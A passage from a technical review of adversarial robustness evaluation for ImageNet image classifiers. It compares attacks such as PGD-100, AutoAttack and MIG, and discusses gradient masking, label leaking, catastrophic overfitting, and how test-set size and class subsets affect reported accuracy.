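PGD-100 is the strongest plain attack that ImageNet papers commonly report. Peng and colleagues give both PGD-100 and AutoAttack figures at 4/255 for their three standard networks and the redesigned versions:

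| Network | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.96% | 34.96% | 4.00 |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 | 47.77% | 44.14% | 3.63 |
| ResNet-101 | 43.17% | 39.78% | 3.39 |
| Redesigned ResNet-101 | 49.30% | 46.26% | 3.04 |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 45.27% | 42.00% | 3.27 |
| Redesigned WideResNet-101-2 | 51.03% | 48.94% | 2.09 |

They ran PGD on all 50,000 validation images but probably ran AutoAttack on only the 5,000 RobustBench images. Singh and colleagues tested what appear to be the smallest and largest redesigned networks on those 5,000, and their AutoAttack figures differ from the ones above by 0.02 points, or one image. Using different sets of images for the two attacks, as they probably did, could make each drop in accuracy look about a point larger or smaller.

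*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* avoids this problem by using the same 1,000 images for both attacks. It reports PGD-100 and AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 for 17 models from RobustBench. Accuracy is 1.1 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, with a median difference of 2.5 points and a mean of 3.0. For thirteen models, the difference is between 2 and 4 points. Four more models that Liu and colleagues trained, tested on the same images, differ by 1.6 to 4.3 points, and including them leaves the median at 2.5.

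Each fall amounts to between 11 and 60 images, so chance could easily shift it by a point. But two models that appear in both sets of results fall by similar amounts in each, which suggests that the measurements are fairly stable. The largest redesigned network falls by 2.1 points in Peng and colleagues' results and by 2.3 on the 1,000 images, while Salman's WideResNet-50-2 falls by 3.1 and 3.7 points.

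Less robust models tend to lose more accuracy when AutoAttack replaces PGD-100. Among the 21 models, the six with the lowest PGD-100 accuracy lose 3.9 points on average, and the six with the highest lose 2.0. The table of standard and redesigned networks shows the same tendency. PGD-100 therefore understates the benefit of Peng and colleagues' redesign. The redesign improves ResNet-50 by 8.8 points under PGD-100 and 9.2 under AutoAttack, and it improves WideResNet-101-2 by 5.8 points under PGD-100 and 6.9 under AutoAttack.

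A weaker attack can also exaggerate one model's lead over another. The 6.0-point fall was for a 2024 WideResNet-50-2 that RobustBench lists as Chen. It has the same design and number of parameters as Salman's 2020 model. The newer model leads by 4.7 points under PGD-100 but by only 2.4 under AutoAttack, so about half of the apparent progress disappears. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem leads their ViT-S with a ConvStem by 3.3 points under PGD-100 but by only 0.6 under AutoAttack.

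### When the order of two models changes

The ranking of the 17 models is nearly the same under both attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.994. Of the 136 possible pairs, two change order. Adding Liu and colleagues' four models brings the total to 210 pairs and adds three more reversals:

| Ahead under PGD-100 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Ahead under AutoAttack | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
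| WideResNet-50-2 (Chen) | 48.4% | 42.4% | XCiT-S12 | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Swin-L (Rodríguez-Muñoz) | 58.9% | 55.5% | ViT-B + ConvStem (Singh) | 57.9% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-101 (Liu) | 46.5% | 42.2% | XCiT-S12 | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L (Liu) | 61.7% | 60.1% | ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem (Singh) | 61.6% | 60.5% |
| Swin-L (Xu) | 64.4% | 61.4% | Swin-L (Liu) | 63.9% | 62.3% |

In the last pair, the choice of attack changes which of the 21 models ranks first. Under PGD-100, the most robust is a Swin-L that RobustBench lists under the name Xu. Under AutoAttack, it is the Swin-L that Liu and colleagues trained. The leads under AutoAttack are all between 4 and 9 images out of 1,000, so another sample of photographs might reverse some of them. PGD-100 is good enough to separate the strong models from the weak ones, but not to rank models with similar robustness.

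Comparing one model's PGD-100 figure with another's AutoAttack figure is a more serious mistake than using PGD-100 for both. By Bunzel's figures, neighbouring models on RobustBench's ImageNet track are about 1.3 points apart on average. A typical gap of 2.5 points between the two attacks is therefore equivalent to about two places in the ranking, and the largest gap, 6 points, to four or five.

### Most of the way for a fraction of the cost

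Full AutoAttack is slow, so Singh and colleagues used a shorter test when they needed many measurements, such as when comparing image sizes. They ran targeted APGD for 40 steps towards each of three wrong classes. This takes 120 gradient evaluations for an image that withstands the whole attack, compared with 1,900 for AutoAttack. They estimate that the two tests' results differ by roughly 1 to 2 points at 4/255.

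PGD-100 takes nearly as much computation as the targeted test, at 100 gradient evaluations, and its typical error is 2.5 points. The two error estimates come from different sets of models, so the targeted test's advantage is approximate, but it fits the earlier evidence that choosing good targets matters more than adding steps. An error of 1 to 2 points is harmless in a search for the best image size if it is about the same at every size. Singh and colleagues measured the best-scoring sizes again with full AutoAttack rather than rely on that.

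### Two models that tie under MultiTargeted

A stronger attack shrank the measured benefit of adding denoising layers to the ResNet-152 model published by Xie and colleagues. At epsilon 16/255, the model with denoising layers was 3.4 points more accurate than the plain one in the original random-target test, but only 1.2 points more accurate under the untargeted attack of Qin and colleagues.

Gowal and colleagues then compared PGD and MultiTargeted at 16/255 on these two models and on a third that they had trained themselves. They gave both attacks the same amount of computation, which came to 8,000 steps per image with two target classes. MultiTargeted used 20 runs of 200 steps for each target class, and PGD used the same total number of runs without targets. The researchers also searched for the best PGD settings on each model but left the MultiTargeted settings fixed.

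All three models had lower accuracy under MultiTargeted than under PGD once MultiTargeted used at least two target classes. The plain and denoising models tied under MultiTargeted, although the denoising model had higher accuracy under PGD. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising layers leave an attacker fewer wrong classes to reach, which is when MultiTargeted gains most over PGD.

Both models score close to zero at 16/255, which leaves little room for a difference, so the tie would be weak evidence by itself. But the plain design scored slightly higher in Qin and colleagues' untargeted test at 4/255, where a real advantage could easily have shown up.

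### PGD-20 against a slower but weaker attack

Some multi-step attacks are much weaker than plain PGD. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 ImageNet models at a budget of 2/255. They tested the models at budgets from 1/255 to 5/255 with two untargeted attacks, PGD-20 on all 50,000 validation images and MIG (momentum integrated gradients) on 1,600.

For each step, MIG makes 20 copies of the current image, from almost black to full brightness, and averages the model's gradients over them. It multiplies the average for each pixel value by the value itself, adds the result to the totals from earlier steps, and moves each pixel value according to the sign of its total. The purpose is to find changes that will also fool other models, whose gradients the attacker can't see. As a test of the model that supplies the gradients, it does badly:

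| Test budget | ResNet-50, PGD-20 | ResNet-50, MIG | ViT-Large/16, PGD-20 | ViT-Large/16, MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 45.33% | 48.31% | 54.65% | 59.94% |
| 2/255 | 31.49% | 37.44% | 36.62% | 45.06% |
| 3/255 | 20.56% | 26.37% | 22.21% | 35.62% |
| 4/255 | 13.21% | 20.00% | 12.55% | 29.00% |
| 5/255 | 8.15% | 16.12% | 6.74% | 24.25% |

At 5/255, the ResNet-50's robust accuracy is about twice as high under MIG as under PGD-20, and the large vision transformer's is more than three times as high. Across 35 of the 36 models, the MIG figure at this budget is higher by 3.5 to 17.5 points, with a median of 9.2. Chance variation in a sample of 1,600 images is about two points either way, too little to explain these differences. The comparison leaves out ViT-Small/32 because its MIG figures are identical to ViT-Small/16's at every budget, which looks like a copying error.

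The ranking changes too. ViT-Large/16 comes second among the 35 models under MIG at 5/255 and 29th under PGD-20. Awad and colleagues estimate that MIG takes about seven times as long as PGD-20. To save time, they calculated its gradients only for the 5/255 attack and reused them for the smaller budgets. This doesn't affect the 5/255 results, where the gap is widest.

The attack is probably weak because most of its gradients come from darkened copies of the image. Their average gives a direction that works fairly well across many versions of the image, while PGD follows the gradient at the exact image it is attacking. Averaging may help against an unknown model, but a tester with full access to the model loses information and gains nothing from it.

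### Estimating the gap at 8/255

Singh and colleagues list AutoAttack figures at 8/255 without matching PGD-100 figures. Comparing their 19.7% for a ResNet-50 with MadryLab's 19.52% under PGD-100 doesn't measure the effect of the attack, because the two ResNet-50s are different models.

At 8/255, the robust Swin-L that Liu, Hu and colleagues attacked was 2.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under APGD alone. At 4/255, the difference was 2.3 and 2.4 points for the two XCiT models. The gap in percentage points is about the same at both budgets, but as a share of the remaining accuracy it is larger at 8/255, nearly 8% compared with 5%. Three models of two designs only weakly suggest that the gap in points carries over from 4/255 to 8/255.

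At 4/255, the standard ResNet-50 in Peng and colleagues' results scored 4.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, a relative drop of 10.3%. If MadryLab's ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 had a similar drop, its published 19.52% would fall to 15.5% using the drop in points, or 17.5% using the relative drop. The ResNet-50 that scored 19.7% would then be about 2 to 4 points more robust than MadryLab's, and the near tie between their published figures would come from the difference in attacks.

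The same calculation for the largest redesigned network lowers its accuracy at 8/255 from 25.31% to between 23.2% and 24.3%. The actual drop may be larger, because the network was almost certainly trained at 4/255. MadryLab's tests strengthened the attack only by adding steps, and this removed a larger share of a model's accuracy when the test budget was twice the training budget.

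## When does a weak test give a completely wrong figure?

Most robust ImageNet models score a few points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, but some other models lose almost all their accuracy under a stronger test. In 2016, an ImageNet model classified 74.5% of photographs correctly under a one-step attack at 8/255, while a model trained in the same way scored 3.0% under a 10-step attack at the same epsilon.

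Adversarial training lowers a network's loss on the images that the training attack produces. That loss can fall because the network has become harder to fool, or because its gradients no longer lead the attack to the images that fool it. The second case is called gradient masking, and it looks the same as real robustness in both the training loss and a test that uses a similar attack. One-step attacks fail this way most easily. According to a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the apparent robustness of models trained with one-step attacks came mainly from gradient masking.

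### Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones

The 2016 figures come from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, the first large study of adversarial training on ImageNet. The researchers trained a convolutional network called Inception v3 on batches of 32 images and replaced 16 of them with attacked versions. They drew a separate budget for each attacked image, up to 16/255. One version of the network trained on FGSM, which uses the correct label to compute its step. Another trained on a one-step attack towards the class that the model considers least likely, which doesn't need the label. The researchers then tested each version on the 50,000 validation images with the attack it had trained on:

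| Training and test attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At 8/255, the FGSM-trained network classifies 88.7% of attacked photographs correctly, but only 76.6% of clean ones. The 88.7% can't be its robust accuracy, because robust accuracy is never higher than clean accuracy.

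The researchers call this effect label leaking. FGSM follows the gradient of the loss for the correct class, so the pattern it adds to a photo of a husky depends on the label "husky". A single step produces a simple, predictable pattern, and the network learns to infer the label from it. It may then classify the attacked photo correctly even if it mistook the clean one for a malamute. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label, and also with multi-step attacks, presumably because their patterns vary more. An FGSM-trained MNIST model leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test images, too few to outweigh the errors the attack caused. The researchers think this is why nobody had noticed the effect before.

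*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this account. It reports label leaking even with attacks that don't use the correct label. It found that a small step in the attack's direction could slightly lower the loss, so the attack made the image easier to classify. The two explanations are compatible. Training on one-step attacks may make the loss fall along the attack's direction whether or not the attack uses the label, and a direction that depends on the label would give the network more information to exploit.

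Training the ImageNet model on least-likely-class attacks, which don't use the true label, didn't make it robust. It scored 3.0% at 8/255 against a 10-step attack towards the least likely class, barely above the 1.8% of a network with ordinary training. Two years later, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) still reported severe label leaking and gradient masking with one-step training on ImageNet at 16/255.

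The same experiments show that an attack with several steps can still be too weak. An untargeted 10-step attack left the ordinary network with 26.4% accuracy at 8/255. Since the targeted attack had reduced that network to 1.8%, the untargeted figure was at least 24.6 points too high. Trying an attack on an undefended network first would expose this weakness, because a good attack should reduce that network's accuracy to almost zero.

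### The logit-pairing defence and its re-test

In 2018, Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing, which adds a penalty to the training loss $J$:

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\lVert z(x_i)-z(x_i^{\text{adv}})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the list of class scores (logits), $m$ the number of images in the batch and λ the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes the network to give an image and its attacked version the same scores. They reported 27.9% accuracy for an Inception v3 at budgets of up to 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty. Clean accuracy was about 72%.

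Engstrom and colleagues attacked a logit-paired ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released:

| | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | up to 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | at most 10, of up to 2/255 each | up to 1,000, or until the attack converged |
| Target | random or least likely class | random class |
| Accuracy | 27.9% | 0.6% |

Most of the difference between the two accuracies seems to come from the number of attack steps. Engstrom and colleagues started with the defenders' test code, and increasing the steps from the default 20 to 100 already lowered the accuracy substantially.

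They also plotted the loss around test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random direction. Around some images, the logit-paired network had a "bumpier" loss surface than an ordinary network, and the loss close to the original image was lower. On such a surface, PGD starts where the slope is small and makes slow progress. The defence slowed the attack without making the model more robust. PGD needed more steps on the logit-paired network for nearly every image, but it eventually succeeded, and at 16/255 both networks had roughly 0% accuracy.

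The re-test leaves open whether the original 27.9% was accurate. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they hadn't released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) add in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the re-tested model was trained to classify only clean images, and that attacked images were used only in the penalty. The version that Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended is also trained to classify attacked images.

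Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested several versions on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced set of smaller images in 200 classes. They used 1,000 images, random targets and a budget of 16/255. The first model in the table is another one released by Kannan and colleagues, and Mosbach and colleagues trained the rest:

| Model | 10 steps, one start | 400 steps, one start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
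| Released logit-pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Adversarial training on half the images | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| The same with logit pairing | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial training on all images | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| The same with logit pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model scores highest in the weakest test and lowest in the strongest. Logit pairing adds 4.1 points to the model that trains on attacked versions of half the images, but only 0.2 points, or two images, on top of full adversarial training. Even full adversarial training loses 9 points between the first test and the last, so there is no clear cutoff between an ordinary gap and a collapse.

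### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes catastrophic overfitting, in which a model's accuracy against PGD can suddenly drop to nearly 0% partway through one-step training. A trainer who monitors only accuracy against the one-step attack will not notice the drop.

FGSM approximates the loss as linear and moves in one step to the edge of the budget. Suppose the budget is 8 and the loss along the attack's direction peaks at a distance of 4, then drops again before 8. Training with FGSM uses the image at 8, which the network already classifies correctly, so the update has no error to correct. The image at 4 fools the network but never appears in training, though PGD with steps of 2 would reach it.

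*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) discusses earlier work reporting that collapsed networks have a sharp peak of this kind along the FGSM direction. The paper's own measurements show the gradients growing by several orders of magnitude after the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few training attacks start to lower the loss before the network collapses, much like the effect that the *Cascade* paper linked to label leaking.

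Researchers disagree about what starts the collapse. Huang and colleagues found that fitting images with large gradients makes it more likely, so they attack those images with smaller steps. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, point instead to gradients that concentrate in a few pixel values. FGSM moves every value by the same amount, so when the gradient is concentrated, most of the perturbation goes into values that barely affect the loss. They saw this concentration rise sharply as the collapse began, but the timing alone doesn't show which causes the other.

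Larger budgets make a collapse more likely because the loss has to stay nearly linear over a longer distance. On CIFAR-10, de Jorge and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at several budgets and tested each with AutoAttack at its own training budget. Accuracy was 54.0% at 6/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. Starting FGSM from a random point inside the budget helps but does not always prevent a collapse. A network trained that way at 8/255 scored 46.08% against PGD-50 with 10 restarts at 8/255, and one trained at 12/255 scored 0.0% in the same test. Even training with two PGD steps collapsed at larger budgets.

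Their remedy, N-FGSM, adds random noise of up to twice the budget before the step and doesn't clip the result to the budget afterwards. They report no collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 24/255. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that N-FGSM does overfit catastrophically at larger budgets. Different settings may explain the disagreement, since de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise for a wider network at 16/255.

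They also trained ImageNet models with all three methods for 15 epochs. The table gives clean accuracy first and then accuracy against PGD-50 with 10 restarts at the training budget:

| Training attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.72% / 38.21% | 48.50% / 25.86% | 48.55% / 0.08% |
| FGSM with a random start | 56.29% / 36.86% | 50.81% / 25.12% | 47.67% / 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 54.39% / 38.07% | 47.56% / 26.28% | 47.70% / 17.12% |

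Plain FGSM training produces a respectably robust network at 4/255 but one with no robustness at 6/255. Clean accuracy can't be used to detect this collapse, because it is almost the same at both budgets for the collapsed network and for the N-FGSM network, which stayed robust.

Plain FGSM would almost certainly fail at 8/255 as well, but not all one-step training fails near that budget. In the earlier comparison of training budgets, a ResNet-50 trained with Fast-AT at 7.5/255 still had some robustness at 8/255. The network's design also matters. Besides the failures with small first filters mentioned earlier, Peng and colleagues found that making a network deeper and narrower eventually led to a collapse. They recognized such failures by a sudden drop in training loss and a rise in training accuracy, which on their own would look like unusually good progress.

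### Partial masking on CIFAR-10

For some models, the gap between a weak and a strong test is wider than usual but short of a collapse. Mehouachi and Jabari's one-step training method takes smaller steps where the gradient is small. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 51.31% accuracy for it under PGD-50 with 10 restarts and 42.43% under AutoAttack. This gap of 8.9 points is much wider than the few points usual on ImageNet, but the two figures probably come from separate training runs, since the corresponding clean accuracies are 81.67% and 79.81%.

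Mehouachi and Jabari also give results from a benchmark that puts the same trained models through every attack. These are averages over three runs of a ResNet-18 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255:

| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% |
| Mehouachi and Jabari's method | 52.84% | 51.97% | 46.77% |
| SSAT (one step of varying length) | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% |
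| ELLE (one step, with a penalty on curvature) | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% |

Here the gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack for their method is 5.2 points, so differences between runs may explain part of the 8.9 points. The gap for SSAT is 13.1 points. Under PGD-50, SSAT seems to beat multi-step training by 5 points, but under AutoAttack it is 6 points worse.

The ELLE average probably includes one run that collapsed under AutoAttack. The standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy over the three runs is 25.27 points. If two runs scored about the same, they reached roughly 47% and the third only about 3%. Under PGD-50, where the standard deviation is 8.82 points, the same calculation gives about 37% for the outlying run. If it is the same run, AutoAttack removed almost all of the accuracy that PGD-50 had left.

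### Checks that expose a false figure

Testers can look for gradient masking by varying the attack and checking whether the accuracy changes as expected. If it doesn't, the attack is missing some of the model's errors, but the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy even when the check passes.

**Testing at a large budget, where accuracy should be near zero, can expose a weak attack.** At 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same flat grey square. A model gives all of these squares the same label, which is correct for only 0.1% of ImageNet's validation images. An attack that leaves accuracy much higher than that at such a budget isn't working. The label-leaking model shows signs of this problem at smaller budgets, with accuracy of 88.7% at 8/255 and 87.0% at 16/255. The accuracy of MadryLab's ResNet-50 trained at 8/255 falls as expected over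 the same range, from 19.52% to 4.82%.

This check can miss a test that fails only at small budgets. An accuracy curve may reach zero at 64/255 and still be 20 points too high at 8/255. In Balaji and colleagues' random-target tests, accuracy also falls steadily as the budget grows, although an untargeted attack would probably find many more errors.

**Running an attack for more steps can show whether it was too weak.** Going from 20 steps to 100 showed that the logit-pairing model's accuracy had been overstated, whereas it changed the MadryLab model's accuracy by only 0.11 points. But accuracy can also stop falling because the attack is stuck. For SSAT, going from PGD-10 to PGD-50 lowers accuracy by only 0.9 points, and AutoAttack then lowers it by another 13.1. More steps don't help when the gradient is misleading, but a different loss or new starting points might.

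**Compare with an attack that uses no gradients.** Such an attack has less information, so it should find fewer errors than a gradient attack. If it finds more, the gradients are misleading or the gradient attack has poor settings. Mosbach and colleagues ran this comparison on MNIST with SPSA, which estimates the slope by trying small random changes to the image and observing how the loss responds. One of their models had trained with logit squeezing, another proposal of Kannan and colleagues, which penalizes large scores and uses noisy images in place of attacked ones. The budget was 76.5/255, and each test used 1,000 images:

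| Attack | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 small steps, one start | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| SPSA, one start | 54.1% | 92.9% |
| PGD, 200 larger steps, one start | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| PGD, 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

SPSA lowers the logit-squeezing model's accuracy 16.5 points further than the first PGD attack does, a clear sign that the model's 70.6% figure is false. SPSA also lowers the adversarially trained model's accuracy 2.3 points further, but there PGD's small steps are the likelier cause, since PGD matches SPSA when it takes larger steps.

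Comparing PGD with SPSA can also make a wrong figure look reliable. With better settings, PGD beats SPSA by 15 points on the logit-squeezing model, so the model passes the check with a measured accuracy of 39.0%, even though its robust accuracy is at most 5.0%. Bumps in the loss surface obstruct both attacks, because SPSA climbs the same surface using an estimated slope. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error.

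On ImageNet, passing this check probably means even less. A gradient-free attack has to search over 150,528 values per image instead of MNIST's 784, so it may find few errors only because it is inefficient. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the gradient-free Square attack broke no further images on their XCiT model. That is consistent with sound gradients, but a weak search would have given the same result.

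## What else, besides the attack, makes two figures at 8/255 hard to compare?

Two testers who run the same attack at 8/255 can still get different figures if they use different photographs, lists of classes or image sizes. A training budget of 8/255 can also mean different things in different papers. Some researchers doubt that 8/255 is a sensible budget to test at all.

### The number of test photographs

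A robust accuracy depends partly on which photographs happen to be in the test set. If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen photographs withstands the attack, the standard error (the typical size of the chance deviation) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a robust accuracy of 19.5%, this gives:

| Test images | Standard error | 95% range | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25 points | 17.0% to 22.0% | Liu and colleagues; Qin and colleagues; Croce and Hein |
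| 5,000 | 0.56 points | 18.4% to 20.6% | RobustBench; Singh and colleagues; Wang and colleagues; Debenedetti and colleagues |
| 50,000 | 0.18 points | 19.2% to 19.8% | Peng and colleagues; Xie and colleagues; probably MadryLab and Balaji and colleagues |

Eight of the models compared earlier under PGD-100 and AutoAttack show what this looks like in practice. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives their AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 on 1,000 random validation images. A copy of the RobustBench list kept by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, gives it for the leaderboard's 5,000:

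| Model | 1,000 images | 5,000 images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L (Liu) | 62.3% | 59.56% | 2.7 |
| Swin-L (Xu) | 61.4% | 59.68% | 1.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L + ConvStem (Singh) | 60.5% | 57.70% | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L (Liu) | 60.1% | 58.48% | 1.6 |
| ViT-B + ConvStem (Singh) | 56.0% | 54.66% | 1.3 |
| Swin-L (Rodríguez-Muñoz) | 55.5% | 53.82% | 1.7 |
| XCiT-S12 | 43.1% | 41.78% | 1.3 |
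| WideResNet-50-2 (Chen) | 42.4% | 40.60% | 1.8 |

All eight models score higher on the smaller set, so its photographs are probably a little easier. Comparing one model's score on the 1,000 images with another's on the 5,000 would therefore favor the first by about 2 points. Comparing models on the same set is much safer, because the easy photographs help every model, but it can still mislead when their scores are close. The two best Swin-L models rank in the opposite order on the two sets, and so do the two ConvNeXt-L models.

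### Why a shared test set allows finer comparisons

When two models face the same photographs, only the photographs on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose that model A withstands the attack on 195 of 1,000 images and model B on 215. If they had faced separate samples, the standard error of the 2-point difference would be about 1.8 points, and the lead could easily be luck. Now suppose that they faced the same images, and that only B was right on 40 of them and only A on 20. The standard error is then roughly the square root of the number of disagreements, divided by the number of images:

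$$\frac{\sqrt{40+20}}{1000}\approx 0.77\text{ points}$$

The lead is now 2.6 times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence that B is more robust on photographs of this kind.

*Cold Case* (2019), a study of the MNIST test set, gives a more extreme example. A classifier that misreads 1% of the 10,000 digits has an error bar of 0.2 percentage points either way, so two such classifiers need to differ by about 0.4 points before their error bars separate. A paired comparison can detect a difference of 0.04 points, or four digits, but only if the two classifiers agree on almost all the other digits.

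ImageNet models agree less than that, but more than chance would predict. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) studies 66 ordinary ImageNet classifiers. In its calculations, two models that each have a 24.4% error rate are both right or both wrong on at least 85% of images. Two independent models with that error rate would match on about 63%. If robust models under attack also differ on 15% of images, the standard error of a difference is about 0.55 points on 5,000 images. ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem leads XCiT-L by 0.9 points at 8/255. That would be 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive but not decisive.

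Readers usually can't do this calculation because published tables give only each model's total, which fixes the difference between the two kinds of disagreement (40 − 20 in the example) but not their sum. Testers could solve this by publishing the outcome for every image. They could also use the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval, as Russakovsky and colleagues did for the ImageNet competition. Russakovsky and colleagues drew many new samples of the same size from the test images, allowing repeats, and recomputed the accuracy on each. The confidence interval is the range left after discarding the extremes. This takes little extra computation even for a slow attack like AutoAttack, because the tester attacks each image once and resamples the stored results.

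Pairing also helps when researchers choose their designs using the images they later test on, as Peng and colleagues did. *Cold Case* concludes that choices between models should stay valid under such reuse for far longer than the error rates. A redesigned network's lead over a standard one is therefore more trustworthy than its exact score.

### Fewer classes, or smaller pictures

Adversarial training on all of ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so many papers use a subset and keep the name. ImageNet-100 has 100 of the 1,000 classes. Imagenette has ten classes that are easy to tell apart. Restricted ImageNet merges related classes into nine broad groups such as "dog" and "bird", so mistaking a husky for a malamute no longer counts as an error.

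Removing wrong classes can only help a given model on a given photograph, because the model has fewer wrong answers to choose from. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) took an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 classes and blocked 900 of its answers. Its clean accuracy on the remaining classes was 94.2%, compared with about 76% for the same type of network choosing among all 1,000.

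The same thing happens under attack. Suppose an attacker can make the model assign the husky photograph to any of 10 wrong classes. If someone keeps 99 of the 999 wrong classes at random, there is about a 35% chance that none of those 10 is among them. An ideal untargeted attack that succeeds on 100 such photographs with the full list of classes would therefore succeed on only about 65 with the short list, given the same model and budget.

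Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet-100, a subset they made by taking every tenth ImageNet class in order of class code. Their best accuracy at 8/255 was 66.9%, under a 200-step attack with random targets. Balaji and colleagues' uniform ResNet-50 scored 49.11% at the same budget, also with random targets, but on all 1,000 classes. The smaller number of classes probably explains most of the 17.8-point gap, though the training differed too. MadryLab's 19.52% differs from the 66.9% in both the attack, which was untargeted, and the number of classes, which was 1,000.

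Singh and colleagues provide a comparison in which the attack stays the same. They took their ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, already fine-tuned at 8/255 on ImageNet, and trained it further on three other datasets. AutoAttack at 8/255 then gave:

| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 224 × 224 | 71.7% | 33.2% |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 224 × 224 | 83.98% | 54.77% |
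| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32 × 32 | 74.83% | 34.24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32 × 32 | 93.55% | 58.17% |

These datasets are not subsets of ImageNet, but they show how much the data alone can change robust accuracy. Flowers-102 images are as large as ImageNet's, yet the model scores over 21 points higher on them. CIFAR-100 has about as many classes as Flowers-102, but the model's score on it is close to its ImageNet score. The number of classes therefore explains only part of the difference, and no fixed correction can convert a result on one dataset into a result on another.

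Downsampled versions of ImageNet keep all 1,000 classes but shrink the pictures, often to 32 or 64 pixels a side. Shrinking removes detail that a classifier could use, which tends to lower robust accuracy, but it also leaves the attacker fewer values to change, which tends to raise it. Results on these versions may therefore overestimate or underestimate robust accuracy on full-size images.

Findings about adversarial training on one dataset may not hold on another. An earlier study concluded from CIFAR-10 and Imagenette that longer adversarial training doesn't improve robustness. But when Singh and colleagues extended training on ImageNet from 50 to 300 epochs for six models, AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 rose for all six, by 2.0 to 5.7 points.

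### Training budgets drawn at random

"Trained at 8/255" normally means that every training image had a budget of 8/255. Kang and colleagues instead drew the budget for each training attack at random between zero and 8/255, with every value equally likely. They report that this random scaling improves accuracy against smaller perturbations.

Training with varying budgets is not equivalent to uniform training at 8/255, whether the maximum is 8/255 or 16/255. With a maximum of 8/255, the average budget is only 4/255, and only a quarter of the attacks exceed 6/255. A maximum of 16/255 raises the average to 8/255, but the training then includes attacks up to twice as large as any used in uniform training.

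The milder training probably helps explain their high clean accuracy. On ImageNet-100, training with a maximum of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 6.9 points, from 86.7% to 79.8%. MadryLab's ResNet-50, trained on the full dataset with a uniform budget of 8/255, lost 28.2 points. Fewer classes and random-target training must also account for some of the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

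The 66.9% may not come from the model trained with a maximum budget of 8/255. Kang and colleagues trained models with maximum budgets from 1/255 to 32/255 and reported the highest accuracy that any model reached at each test budget.

### Testing at a higher resolution

Testers can choose an image size other than the usual 224 by 224 pixels. Singh and colleagues found that a model trained only at 224 pixels can become more robust when tested on larger versions of the same photographs. Wang and colleagues list the Singh group's ConvNeXt-L with a ConvStem at 57.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255 with 224-pixel images and 59.4% with 320-pixel images. Clean accuracy also rose, from 77.0% to 78.2%.

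This is surprising because the larger image should favour the attacker, who can change 307,200 values instead of 150,528, each by the same amount as before. Singh and colleagues explain that higher resolution makes the attack more powerful but also helps the model recognise the object, as researchers already knew from ordinary classifiers. At 4/255 the second effect is larger, up to a certain resolution. Better recognition of clean images doesn't fully explain the result for ConvNeXt-L, since its robust accuracy rose by more than its clean accuracy. Perhaps the extra detail also widens the correct class's lead on photographs that the model already got right.

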